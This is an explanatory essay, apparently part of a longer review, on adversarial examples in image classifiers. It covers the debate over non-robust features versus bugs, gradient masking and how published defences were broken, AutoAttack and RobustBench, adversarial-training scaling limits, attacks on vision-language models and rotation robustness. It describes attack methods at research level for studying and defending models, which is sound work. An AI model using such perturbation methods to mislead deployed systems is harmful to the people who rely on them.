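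Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features from the training images. They used an adversarially trained network, which had learned from images altered to fool it. For each training picture x, they started with an unrelated picture and changed it until the network's last layer before the class scores gave nearly the same output as for x. They then gave the changed picture the label of x. If that layer responds mainly to robust features, the new training set contains little else that predicts the label. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a normally trained network.

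| How the network learned | Unaltered CIFAR-10 test pictures | ℓ2 budget 0.25 | ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, pictures rebuilt from the adversarially trained network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, pictures rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

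The third network became moderately robust although nobody attacked it during training, so the training pictures themselves affect how vulnerable a network is. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that adversarial vulnerability is "a direct result of our models' sensitivity to well-generalizing features". On this view, a tail or an ear is no more natural to a classifier than any other pattern that predicts the label equally well. This view also explains transfer, since networks that learn from similar photographs should pick up similar features. In line with this, when Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the shifted labels, the ones that learned most from them were also misled most often by the original network's adversarial images.

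These results count against one version of the curve-fitting charge, that networks merely memorise chance details of their training pictures, because such details would not have helped on new photographs. But a non-robust feature is a statistical regularity that people cannot see and that need not relate to the object, which is close to what critics mean by curve fitting. The experiments also do not show how much an ordinary network depends on such features. The last two rows of the table suggest that either kind of feature alone is enough for accuracy above 85%, so one cannot divide the original 95% between them.

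*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, a response by Eric Wallace, offers a more mundane explanation, that the new network learns the old one's behaviour from the labels. The Ilyas group replied that the result holds when the two networks have different architectures, so the new one cannot be copying weights. It can inherit features, and it would do badly on real photographs if those features were useless there.

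### Adversarial images that teach nothing

Nakkiran showed that an attacker can mislead a network without using any such features. His attack pushes a picture towards the target class for one network and, at the same time, towards the correct class for ten others with the same design and different random starting weights. It minimises

L(f, x, target) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

where f is the network under attack and the fᵢ are the ten others. With a budget of 8/255, the attack still misled its target 98.6% of the time. Only 0.8% of the images transferred to a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD.

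Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with shifted labels. A network trained on ordinary PGD images labelled 23.7% of real test pictures correctly, while one trained on the new images labelled 2.5% correctly. The second network had learned from what the pictures visibly showed, and it gave 75.9% of the test pictures the shifted label, calling birds cats as in its training data. So the perturbations in the new images held almost nothing that a new network could learn from. Nakkiran calls such adversarial images bugs, meaning errors of one particular classifier rather than facts about the photographs.

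He also built a task in which bugs are the only possible explanation. Each picture is all black or all white, apart from slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the pictures have the wrong label. If black is −1 and white is +1, a simple rule can withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. A network trained on 10,000 of these pictures was robust after a single pass through them. But once it had trained until it fitted 99.9% of them, including those with wrong labels, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test picture. The charge of curve fitting is literally true here, because the network bent its boundary around individual mislabelled examples.

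In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted these results and said they had never claimed that adversarial images cannot be bugs. They argued that fixing the bugs will not be enough while networks also use non-robust features. They added that Nakkiran's images did not transfer to other networks and were not useful for training, which is consistent with transfer depending on shared features. The forum post *Ironing Out the Squiggles* similarly argues that accidental quirks of hastily built systems would be unlikely to produce the same wrong answer in several of them.

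### Errors in noise and dimpled boundaries

Two other accounts rely on the shape of the boundary between classes and don't require a special kind of feature. Nic Ford and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) that a network's weakness to adversarial images follows from its errors on pictures with random noise. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of 150,528 colour values moves a picture a straight-line distance of about 39. If the boundary is straight and the network mislabels 1% of these noisy pictures, the boundary is only about 0.23 from the original, because almost all of the noise runs parallel to it. An attacker who moves the picture directly towards the boundary therefore needs a change about 170 times smaller than the noise.

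On this account, adversarial images result from the ordinary mistakes a classifier makes on noisy images and are not a separate defect. Any classifier that makes a few such mistakes will have adversarial images close to most pictures, so the curve-fitting charge would need support from the ordinary mistakes. Ilyas and colleagues call this a natural explanation but object that it does not explain why the mistakes in noise occur. Non-robust features could cause them, since noise should disturb these features more than others.

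*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, by Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, gives the other account. It is based on the fact that natural photographs take up very little of the space of possible pictures. Most combinations of colour values look like static. Photographs lie on or near a thin surface, called a manifold, with perhaps a tenth or a hundredth as many dimensions as the whole space. Training and test pictures all lie near this surface, so ordinary training and testing do not control the network's answers elsewhere.

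Shamir and colleagues describe training in two phases. In the first, the boundary between two classes, such as cats and guacamole, starts in a random position and quickly moves until it lies close to the surface on which photographs lie. In the second, it slowly develops shallow dimples that put each training picture on its correct side, passing just below the cats and just above the guacamole. Shallow dimples are easiest to make when the network's confidence changes steeply at right angles to the surface, and this steepness makes the network easy to attack. A tiny step off the surface from any cat picture crosses the boundary. Because the step does not lead towards real pictures of guacamole, the perturbation looks like noise.

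Shamir and colleagues also explain the training sets with wrong-looking labels, without appealing to features. In their account, the attack moves all the cat pictures slightly below the surface and all the guacamole pictures slightly above it. A new network that learns the shifted pictures with swapped labels has to bend its boundary back between them, and ends up with nearly the same boundary as the original network. Shamir and colleagues say that this does not necessarily contradict the explanation by Ilyas and colleagues.

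They demonstrate the two phases on artificial data, using a line in a plane and a plane in three-dimensional space. The boundary first clings to the data and then forms dimples. The model may also rescue Gary Marcus's explanation for adversarial images, since even a very short step at right angles to the surface may lead outside the training space, to pictures unlike any in training. If so, the failures show that training does not control the function just off the surface, and they provide little evidence about how the network sorts real photographs. The model seems less able to explain why a new network learned almost nothing from Nakkiran's perturbations but a good deal from PGD's, since both kinds move pictures across the boundary.

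*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers another possible explanation. Superposition is the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap and can interfere with one another. Perturbations that exploit this interference would be bugs in Nakkiran's sense, though common ones.

### Which kind do attacks find?

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how many adversarial images exploit bugs in a network and how many use features of the data. They trained five CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, then attacked one of them. A perturbation that changes a feature all such networks use should also affect the other four, while one that exploits a flaw in the attacked network's weights should have little effect on them.

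Their score is the difference between the four networks' average output on the original picture and on the adversarial one, divided by the typical difference between unaltered pictures of the two classes. A score of 1 means the average output changes as much as it typically does between a real cat and a real dog. A score near 0 indicates a bug. The table gives the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.10, for an ordinary network and for one trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly.

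| Budget | Ordinary network: accuracy under attack | Ordinary network: successful attacks scoring below 0.10 | Sharpness-aware network: accuracy under attack | Sharpness-aware network: successful attacks scoring below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

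Most successful attacks on the ordinary network were bugs when the perturbation budget was very small, but almost none were at the usual budget of 8/255. Sharpness-aware training removed many of the bugs but did not make the features harder to manipulate. Manipulating them took an average ℓ2 change of 0.38 with or without this training, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network.

Two checks suggest that the score measures something real. First, Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiments with wrong-looking labels. New networks trained on PGD images labelled 62.0% of real test pictures correctly with random targets and 33.4% with shifted ones, compared with 11.3% and 7.8% for networks trained on images made by Nakkiran's method. Second, they flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured the adversarial images at random. PGD images kept their wrong label 95.1% of the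 time, while 85.7% of the images made by Nakkiran's method went back to the correct label.

This is the best evidence so far that both explanations are partly right. However, the percentages depend on the attack as well as the network. PGD keeps moving the image towards the target class after the label has changed, so with a large budget it adds features even when they aren't needed to change the label. Nakkiran found bugs at 8/255 almost every time because he searched for them specifically. Crawford and colleagues expect a continuous range between the two kinds, and warn that their method assumes separately trained networks learn the same features.

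The two kinds of failure bear differently on the curve-fitting charge. A failure through a non-robust feature reveals something the network relies on when it labels ordinary photographs correctly, whereas a bug is an error in one set of weights and reveals little about that. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that non-robust features can also mislead standard networks without an attacker. It identifies unaltered test pictures on which robust networks do better than standard ones, and attributes the difference to these features.

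### Artefacts and real properties

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) questions whether it is a mistake to use these features, and connects the question to a puzzle by Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald found so far fits "emeralds are grue" as well as "emeralds are green", yet nobody expects blue emeralds. W. V. Quine answered that evolution has shaped people to notice properties that were useful to their ancestors, such as green. Buckner observes that this gives people some reason to trust the patterns they notice but does not show that other patterns are unreliable, so a pattern that people cannot see might be just as good a basis for prediction.

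A pattern can be useful for prediction without being a property of the thing observed. Debates about adversarial images had usually sorted patterns into signal and noise, and Buckner adds artefacts, which the process of observation creates but which can still predict something reliably. A lens flare in a photograph indicates where the light source is and how bright it is, but the lens produced the flare and nothing in the scene looks like it. On one of Buckner's cycling routes, sunlight flickering through the trees reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. The aura predicted perfectly that he was in that forest, but it was not a property of the forest.

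Patterns that people cannot see can also be real. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see strong contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to most people. Someone who dismissed those contrasts as errors because people cannot see them would misunderstand the birds' mating displays. Non-robust features might be artefacts, like lens flare, or real patterns, like those in the plumage. Buckner argues that researchers have to find out which before they dismiss such features or base science on them. Whether a feature counts as an artefact may depend on the purpose, since a film director can want lens flare in a scene.

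If non-robust features are artefacts, the charge of curve fitting still mostly holds, because part of the network's success would come from by-products of its own processing. If they are real properties of the objects, the network is using content that people miss, and its weakness is that an attacker can easily forge it. Buckner goes further and says that there is usually no true answer to what an artificially made adversarial image depicts. That seems too strong for a perturbed photograph. The camera was pointing at a panda, and later changes to the file do not alter that, so "gibbon" is wrong whatever pattern led to it. His question applies better to unaltered pictures, where the same pattern may help a network label a gibbon correctly.

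Buckner suggests three ways to make progress. Researchers could classify the features and trace each type to the design choices that produce it. They could test whether intervening on a feature changes anything else in the world. Intervening on a migraine aura, for example, would not change the forest. They could also look for the same features with different methods, because a pattern that only one method detects is more likely to be an artefact.

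Adversarial images transfer between architectures, which suggests that non-robust features do not depend on one network design. The four comparison networks of Crawford and colleagues are weaker evidence, because they had the same design and training procedure as the network under attack and could share its artefacts. However, *Natural Jammers* describes work from 2023 in which Ang Li and colleagues argued that non-robust features are useful only to networks that learn from labelled examples. If they are right, many of these features are probably closer to artefacts than to real properties of the objects in the images.

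## How is adversarial robustness measured, and how far has it come?

Reported robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as the network. An image counts as robust if the attack fails on it, but an attack can fail either because the network is hard to mislead or because the attack is weak. Many defences that looked strong when published failed against more careful attacks.

### Hidden gradients

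PGD follows the gradient of the loss, so a defence that makes the gradient useless will stop PGD even if the network has as many adversarial images as before. Researchers call this gradient masking. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 10 before passing the picture to the network. A value of 113 becomes 110. If the attacker raises it by a tiny amount, it still becomes 110, so the loss doesn't change and the gradient is zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. But if the attacker raises the value by 3, to 116, it becomes 120, so the rounding has enlarged a change of 3 into a change of 10. An attacker can find such changes by calculating the gradient as if the rounding were not there.

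Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference that were supposed to work even against an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks designed around this weakness defeated six of those seven completely and one partially.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* distinguishes three ways of spoiling a gradient and gives an attack technique for each. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) defines them roughly as follows:

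- Shattered gradients occur when the defence includes a step, such as rounding, that has no gradient or gives a wrong one.
- Stochastic gradients occur when the defence changes the network or the picture at random, so the gradient differs from one run to the next.
- Exploding or vanishing gradients often occur when the defence runs a network many times and feeds each output back in as the next input.

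Researchers have also used a checklist of five warning signs to decide whether a defence depends on gradient masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that a defence may show none of these signs and still mask its gradients.

### The multi-scale defence

A more recent case shows how hard such a question can be to settle. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) takes inspiration from human eyes, which constantly make small movements and have high resolution only at the centre of the visual field. Its network receives each picture at four resolutions at once (32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across). Each copy gets random noise, a random shift of up to 3 pixels and slight random changes in contrast and colour.

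The network also combines the scores of simple classifiers trained on many of its layers, using a rule that Fort and Lakshminarayanan called CrossMax. They did this because they had found that when an attack changes a network's final answer from "dog" to "car", the intermediate layers still respond mostly as they would to a dog.

Averaging the layers' scores would let an attacker change the result by concentrating on one layer. Suppose two layers score "dog" above "car", by 5 to 4 and 6 to 3, and the attacker has pushed a third layer's scores to 2 for "dog" and 20 for "car". The averages are about 4.3 for "dog" and 9 for "car", so the attacker wins. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, which gives "dog" 0, 0 and −18, and "car" −1, −3 and 0. It then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers, which changes nothing here because both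 are already 0. Finally, it ranks each class's scores and takes the one at a fixed position. If it takes the middle score, "dog" wins by 0 to −1.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, at the usual budget of 8/255. Adding some adversarial training raised these figures to 78% and 51%, which would have been the best results at the time. Attacks on their network tended to produce pictures that people could recognise as the target class, and they hypothesised that a network with this property will usually be robust.

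In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the network from its public code and found two signs of masking. First, slight changes to the picture made the loss jump sharply up and down. Second, when they replaced the last layer so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial image nearby, the original attack found it only 60% of the time.

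They then built a stronger attack. It computes each perturbation on a copy of the network that averages the layers' scores instead of using CrossMax, then applies it to the real network. It also averages the gradient over many random versions of the picture, because a single version is a poor guide to the others. The table shows how the accuracy fell with each improvement.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
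|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, the standard test | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on the averaging copy | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random versions | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

An earlier version of this evaluation, by four of the seven researchers, had reduced the robust accuracy almost to zero, but its attack exceeded the allowed budget of 8/255. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds and measured the budget in each round from the previous round's output instead of the original picture. The changes therefore reached about 16/255 after two rounds and could reach 160/255 after twenty. Fort discovered the error when he tried to reproduce the result, and the table above comes from the corrected version.

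Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reports a preliminary robust accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence against a correct attack. This is compatible with the result from Zhang and colleagues, who used only 100 test pictures and could not test the strongest networks because they were not public. Both results are well below the original 48%. The evidence also went against the hypothesis about recognisable attacks, since the network produced recognisable pictures and was still easy to mislead.

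### AutoAttack and RobustBench

To compare defences fairly, testers need a strong attack that works without adjustments for each network. Most of them use AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, as Croce and colleagues describe:

1. A version of PGD adjusts its own step size and raises the usual training loss.
2. The same method raises a different loss, based on the gaps between the class scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't affect this loss, so a network cannot hide behind very large or very small scores.
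3. An attack called FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer to a chosen class.
4. Square Attack uses only the network's outputs and needs no gradient, so it can succeed where masking stops the others.

Each attack targets only the pictures on which the previous ones failed, and a picture counts as robust only if all four fail. Suppose a network labels 940 of 1,000 unaltered pictures correctly. The first attack misleads it on 190 of these, which leaves 750. The second succeeds on 25 more, the third on 4 and the fourth on 1, so 720 remain. The robust accuracy is 72%, because it is calculated over all 1,000 pictures, including the 60 that the network got wrong at the start. Stopping after the first attack would have given 75%.

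AutoAttack can still overestimate a network's robustness. It gave one model on the RobustBench leaderboard a robust accuracy of 18.50%, but Square Attack had done much better than the gradient attacks, a sign that the estimate might be too high. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, the figure fell to 7.40%.

RobustBench has leaderboards for perturbations bounded in ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm and for common corruptions, such as noise and blur. The corruption score is an average over many kinds and strengths of corruption, so it doesn't measure the worst case an attacker could find. Each entry on the perturbation leaderboards lists clean and robust accuracy, the type of network and whether its training used extra data. If another attack lowers a network's accuracy further than AutoAttack does, the leaderboard shows that result too.

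The benchmark excludes defences that tend to make standard attacks fail without making the model more robust. An entry must have gradients that are not zero almost everywhere, must always give the same output for the same image, and must not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image. The multi-scale defence breaks the second rule because it randomly alters every image. Croce and colleagues accept that their rules may exclude some good defences, and prefer this to publishing unreliable scores.

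Another approach is to prove that no perturbation within the budget can change the network's answer. This gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas an attack gives an upper bound. The lower bound is often far below the true robust accuracy, especially for networks not trained with such proofs in mind, so RobustBench does not use it.

### Training against the attacker

Adversarial training is behind almost all of the results that have survived. The basic idea is to attack the network during training and teach it to give the right answer anyway. As a formula, training looks for the weights θ that solve

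min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here f_θ is the network with weights θ, and E is the average over training pictures x with labels y. The inner maximum finds the perturbation δ that raises the loss L most, and the outer part is ordinary training on the perturbed pictures. In practice, each training step runs PGD against the current network on each picture in a batch, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed pictures. Each step needs new attacks because the weights have changed.

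In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained networks on pictures perturbed by ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), with a step size of 2/255. They estimate that a ten-step attack makes each round of training take nine times as much computation as usual. Their loss combines the errors on clean and perturbed pictures, because a network trained only on perturbed pictures may do worse on clean ones.

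CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures. Researchers found that adversarial training works better with far more, so they began training image generators on CIFAR-10 and using the output as extra examples. Before Bartoldson and colleagues' work, they had used up to 50 million of these synthetic pictures. Larger networks also help, but Bartoldson and colleagues found that the previous record holder was too large for the number of pictures it was trained on. Using the same amount of computation, they trained a network less than a third of its size on more pictures, and its robust accuracy was about one percentage point higher. Another of their networks, trained only on synthetic pictures, still reached a robust accuracy of 71.7% and an accuracy of 93.27% on unaltered test photographs.

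### The best scores so far

Ordinary networks have a robust accuracy close to zero on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In 2023, adversarial training raised the best figure to 70.69%, and a change in network design raised it to 71.07% later that year. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71%, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%, using a network trained on 500 million samples. The highest figure in *VanillaBench*, also from 2024, is 75.28%, with a clean accuracy of 93.6%. That network has the same design as Bartoldson's but adds MeanSparse, a method that simplifies a network's internal features after training.

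On ImageNet, where the budget is 4/255, the highest robust accuracy in the same survey is 62.12%. Robust ImageNet networks published in 2019 had an average clean accuracy of 62.56%, compared with 72.64% for 2022 and 77.35% for 2024, so newer networks lose less accuracy on ordinary pictures. *VanillaBench* notes that the newest model in RobustBench dates from 2024, so these lists may lack more recent work.

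| Benchmark | Highest robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of that network | Best ordinary network | Average cost of robustness for similar designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% | 7.59 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% | 3.50 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% | 17.47 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ budget 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% | 8.52 points |

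The last column is the main contribution of *VanillaBench*. Papers on robust networks usually report clean and robust accuracy, but not the accuracy of a similar network without adversarial training. The survey makes this comparison for 184 of the 186 robust models on four leaderboards. About half of the comparisons use a related design because nobody has published a figure for the exact one, so the averages are approximate. With exact matches only, the average drops in accuracy ranged from 4.0 to 14.0 points.

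This loss of accuracy would be expected if ordinary networks get part of their accuracy from non-robust features, since adversarial training discourages a network from using them. The loss is largest on CIFAR-100, perhaps because a network needs more fine detail to distinguish 100 classes than ten. Combining a robust network with an ordinary one can reduce the loss. MixedNUTS, a system that does this, has the smallest loss on the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard, with accuracy 4.27 points below that of the best ordinary network.

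### Would more of the same be enough?

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far adversarial training could go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures, and fitted a formula to the results:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

L is the expected loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training pictures. A larger network reduces the first term and more pictures reduce the second, but neither affects E, the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and pictures. In the formula, B and E depend on how closely the synthetic pictures resemble real ones. More realistic pictures lower E and make each additional picture more useful.

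The fitted formula suggests increasing the network and the training set at nearly the same rate. With ten times as much computation, the network should be about 3.0 times as large and the training set about 3.3 times as large. The formula also predicts quickly diminishing returns. With one of the study's better image generators, the predicted loss is 0.61 after 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and could never fall below 0.56. Perfect synthetic images would lower these figures to 0.53 and 0.48.

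The floor corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90% on CIFAR-10. Reaching it would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 fast 2024 graphics processors. The best network in the study used a little over 10²¹ operations. Such a long extrapolation is uncertain, and it covers only one family of convolutional networks with one training method. However, two other versions of the formula gave similar results, and following the study's practical advice led to a new record.

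### Attacked pictures that mislead people

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the limit is 90% and not 100% because some attacks within the budget spoil the picture for people as well as networks. To check, they took the 2,629 test pictures on which AutoAttack had misled their best network. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions before the clean ones, so that they could not remember the right answers. GPT-4, a vision-language model, also labelled the attacked versions. All four rated their confidence as high or low.

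The three people were about 25% less accurate on the attacked pictures than on the clean ones. The team counted an attacked picture as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, so the attack seems to have produced a recognisable object of that class. The others no longer showed a clear object.

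Fort reports something similar on a much smaller scale. At a lecture in 2024, he showed the audience two pictures that an attack on his defence had altered within the usual budget. Asked to choose from a short list of classes, most people made the same mistakes as the network, calling a house a road and the sea a mountain. Two pictures chosen by the speaker are weak evidence, but they suggest that this happens with other networks too.

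These findings weaken the second premise of the curve-fitting argument, that the perturbation leaves the content the same. The premise fails for about 7% of the 10,000 test pictures. Excluding these invalid pictures raises the robust accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' network from 73.71% to 79.49%. But the network still gets 1,902 pictures wrong, 19% of the whole test set, although the right answer is still recognisable by the team's rule. The invalid pictures therefore don't explain most of the gap.

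If the three people had labelled all the other attacked pictures correctly, their average would have been 90.46%, very close to the predicted limit for networks. I would not read much into this match, because the two numbers measure different things. The prediction concerns attacks against enormous future networks, whereas the people saw attacks against one existing network. Attacks against a better network might spoil more pictures or fewer. The sample is also very small, and all three people helped to write the paper.

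### Does more ordinary training help?

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute, so it would be useful if scaling up networks were enough to make them robust. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The six kinds of attack included semi-transparent geometric patterns over the picture, random colour changes, common corruptions and artistic renditions of the object. None of the six uses the network's gradient or limits the size of the pixel changes, so the results are not comparable with RobustBench scores.

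Zimmerli and colleagues measured the attack success rate, the share of correctly labelled pictures that a model gets wrong after the attack alters them. On average, it was 3.2 points lower for every tenfold increase in training data and 13.4 points lower for every tenfold increase in model size. But large models usually train on large datasets, so each figure includes part of the other effect. When they fitted both effects together, a tenfold increase in data accounted for only 0.46 points and a tenfold increase in size for 12.53.

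Size does not fully explain robustness either. The most robust model was the largest version of DINOv2, which learns from carefully selected images without labels. It has 1.14 billion weights and trained on 142 million images. The combined formula predicts that attacks on a model with those figures will succeed about 20% of the time, but only 10.3% did. Two models trained on about 155 times as many images were almost as robust. Zimmerli and colleagues think the quality of the data made the difference, but a comparison of 36 models that differ in many ways at once cannot prove this.

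Six people also labelled pictures with one of the geometric patterns. Their accuracy stayed above 93% even when the pattern was strongest, while the best models mislabelled about 13% of the pictures that the people labelled correctly.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models can reason in words before they answer, which might let them notice that something is wrong with a picture. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *GET RICH OR DIE SCALING*, tested this with Attack-Bard, a set of 200 pictures with perturbations of up to 16/255. The perturbations were computed against other models, so they rely on transfer.

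Three of the models were variants of LLaVA-v1.5, an open vision-language model. The original had no adversarial training. FARE's vision encoder was briefly retrained on perturbed pictures with a perturbation budget of 2/255, while Delta2 was trained adversarially throughout with a budget of 8/255. Each model chose from 30 labels, either directly or after reasoning in writing.

| Model | Clean, direct answer | Clean, with reasoning | Attacked, direct answer | Attacked, with reasoning |
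|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2 | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

Under the attack, the original model lost 31.5 points and Delta2 lost none. Llama-3.2-Vision-90B and Qwen-2.5-VL-72B are many times larger than the LLaVA models, but their size did not protect them. With 1,000 labels to choose from, Llama-3.2-Vision-90B fell from 63.5% to 27.0% and Qwen-2.5-VL-72B from 57.0% to 13.0%.

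McDonald and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps on attacked pictures only if the model is already somewhat robust. In their tests, the gain was statistically significant for FARE and Delta2 but not for the other models. With only 200 pictures, the difference between the models is less clear than these results suggest. The original LLaVA gained 6.5 points from reasoning, compared with 9.5 for FARE, and its gain missed a strict significance threshold but would have met the usual one.

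Other experiments support them better. In one, they used InternVL 3.5, a model trained to reason at length. Thousands of words of reasoning significantly improved its answers on attacked pictures only after they had retrained its vision encoder on perturbed pictures. For an attacked picture of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the retrained model's output mentioned the snout 28 times and gave the correct answer. The original model's output mentioned it four times, concluded that it was absent and gave a wrong answer. Reasoning evidently can't make up for information that the encoder has distorted.

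In another experiment, the attacker had full access to the LLaVA models and tried to make them misreport an object's shape, colour or texture. McDonald and colleagues repeated a true description of the object in the prompt up to five times as a crude way of adding computation. With a very large perturbation budget of 64/255, the repetition raised the average number of PGD steps the attacker needed from 6.2 to 7.4 for the original model and from 25.4 to 63.2 for Delta2. The attacker had to give a football visible corners to make Delta2 call it a cube, whereas something like random noise was enough for the original.

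All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the experiments do not show how the newest commercial systems would do.

### How far do the gains carry over?

A network that trains on ℓ∞ perturbations and then passes a test with them may have learned little beyond resistance to that kind of change. Zimmerli and colleagues found this narrowness in a common convolutional network that they retrained on pictures overlaid with geometric patterns. The network then coped with patterns of other shapes, sizes and angles, but its resistance disappeared when the patterns had new colours.

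Adversarial training within a pixel budget seems to generalise somewhat beyond the training conditions. The test pictures are new, and the attacker computes a new perturbation for each, so the network cannot have memorised them. Delta2 was trained with a budget of 8/255 but kept its accuracy on Attack-Bard's perturbations of 16/255, which came from attacks on other models. In the experiment on shape, colour and texture, 100 steps of PGD at 16/255 never succeeded against Delta2. Croce and colleagues also cite several studies in which networks trained this way resisted kinds of perturbation not used in their training.

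Still, a larger perturbation budget of the same type is a modest extension. The loss of clean accuracy also counts against a general improvement, since a network that had become better at recognising content should not make more mistakes on ordinary photographs. On the evidence, adversarial training probably makes networks rely less on patterns that are easy to forge. This removes one cause of poor generalisation, but it doesn't show how the networks respond when most of the pixels change and the content stays the same.

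## What happens to image classifiers when the picture or the object is turned?

Rotating a picture by 30 degrees or less has caused ordinary image classifiers to make many more mistakes. Rotating the object itself in three dimensions caused even more errors in classifiers from 2018. Newer networks trained on much larger image collections do considerably better, but it is hard to tell whether they generalise to new poses or have seen more poses in training.

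### Turning the flat picture

Engstrom and colleagues combined these turns with small shifts, at most 24 pixels on ImageNet. The table shows the accuracy of five networks on unaltered pictures and under three ways of choosing the turn and shift. In the last column, a picture counts as correct only if the network labels it correctly at all 775 combinations on the grid.

| Test set and training | Unaltered | One random choice | Worst of 10 random choices | Worst on the grid |
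|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training on pixel perturbations | 80.2% | 58.3% | 19.4% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, training on randomly turned and shifted pictures | 90.0% | 90.9% | 79.9% | 58.9% |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet, training on randomly turned and shifted pictures | 66.0% | 68.6% | 50.6% | 32.9% |

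Despite the fall from 92.6% to 2.8%, the network misclassified most pictures at only a few of the 775 combinations of turn and shift. Still, a single random turn and shift reduced the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by about a third. Turning did more harm than shifting. A search over angles alone left accuracy at 24.7% on CIFAR-10 and 45.0% on ImageNet, while a search over shifts alone left it at 66.2% and 60.4%.

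Rotation also pushes the corners of a picture out of the frame. To check whether this loss explained the errors, Engstrom and colleagues put a black border around every picture, so that nothing was cut off, and trained new networks on them. The grid search still reduced accuracy from 91.8% to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.6% to 15.4% on ImageNet. The border does not stop neighbouring pixels from blending, but blending is unlikely to explain the errors. A network trained on turned pictures labelled 90.9% of them correctly (third row of the table), so the blended pictures still contained enough information.

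Adversarial training on pixel perturbations gave almost no protection. On CIFAR-10, the network trained this way scored 6.0% in the worst case, compared with 2.8% for the ordinary network. When the picture was only turned, it scored slightly lower than the ordinary network (21.0% against 24.7%). On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it scored 1.2% in the worst case, against 26.0% for the ordinary network. Engstrom and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of robustness are largely unrelated, and found that combining both attacks lowered accuracy by roughly the sum of their separate effects. However, they ran this comparison only on these two small datasets, and their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was much weaker than today's.

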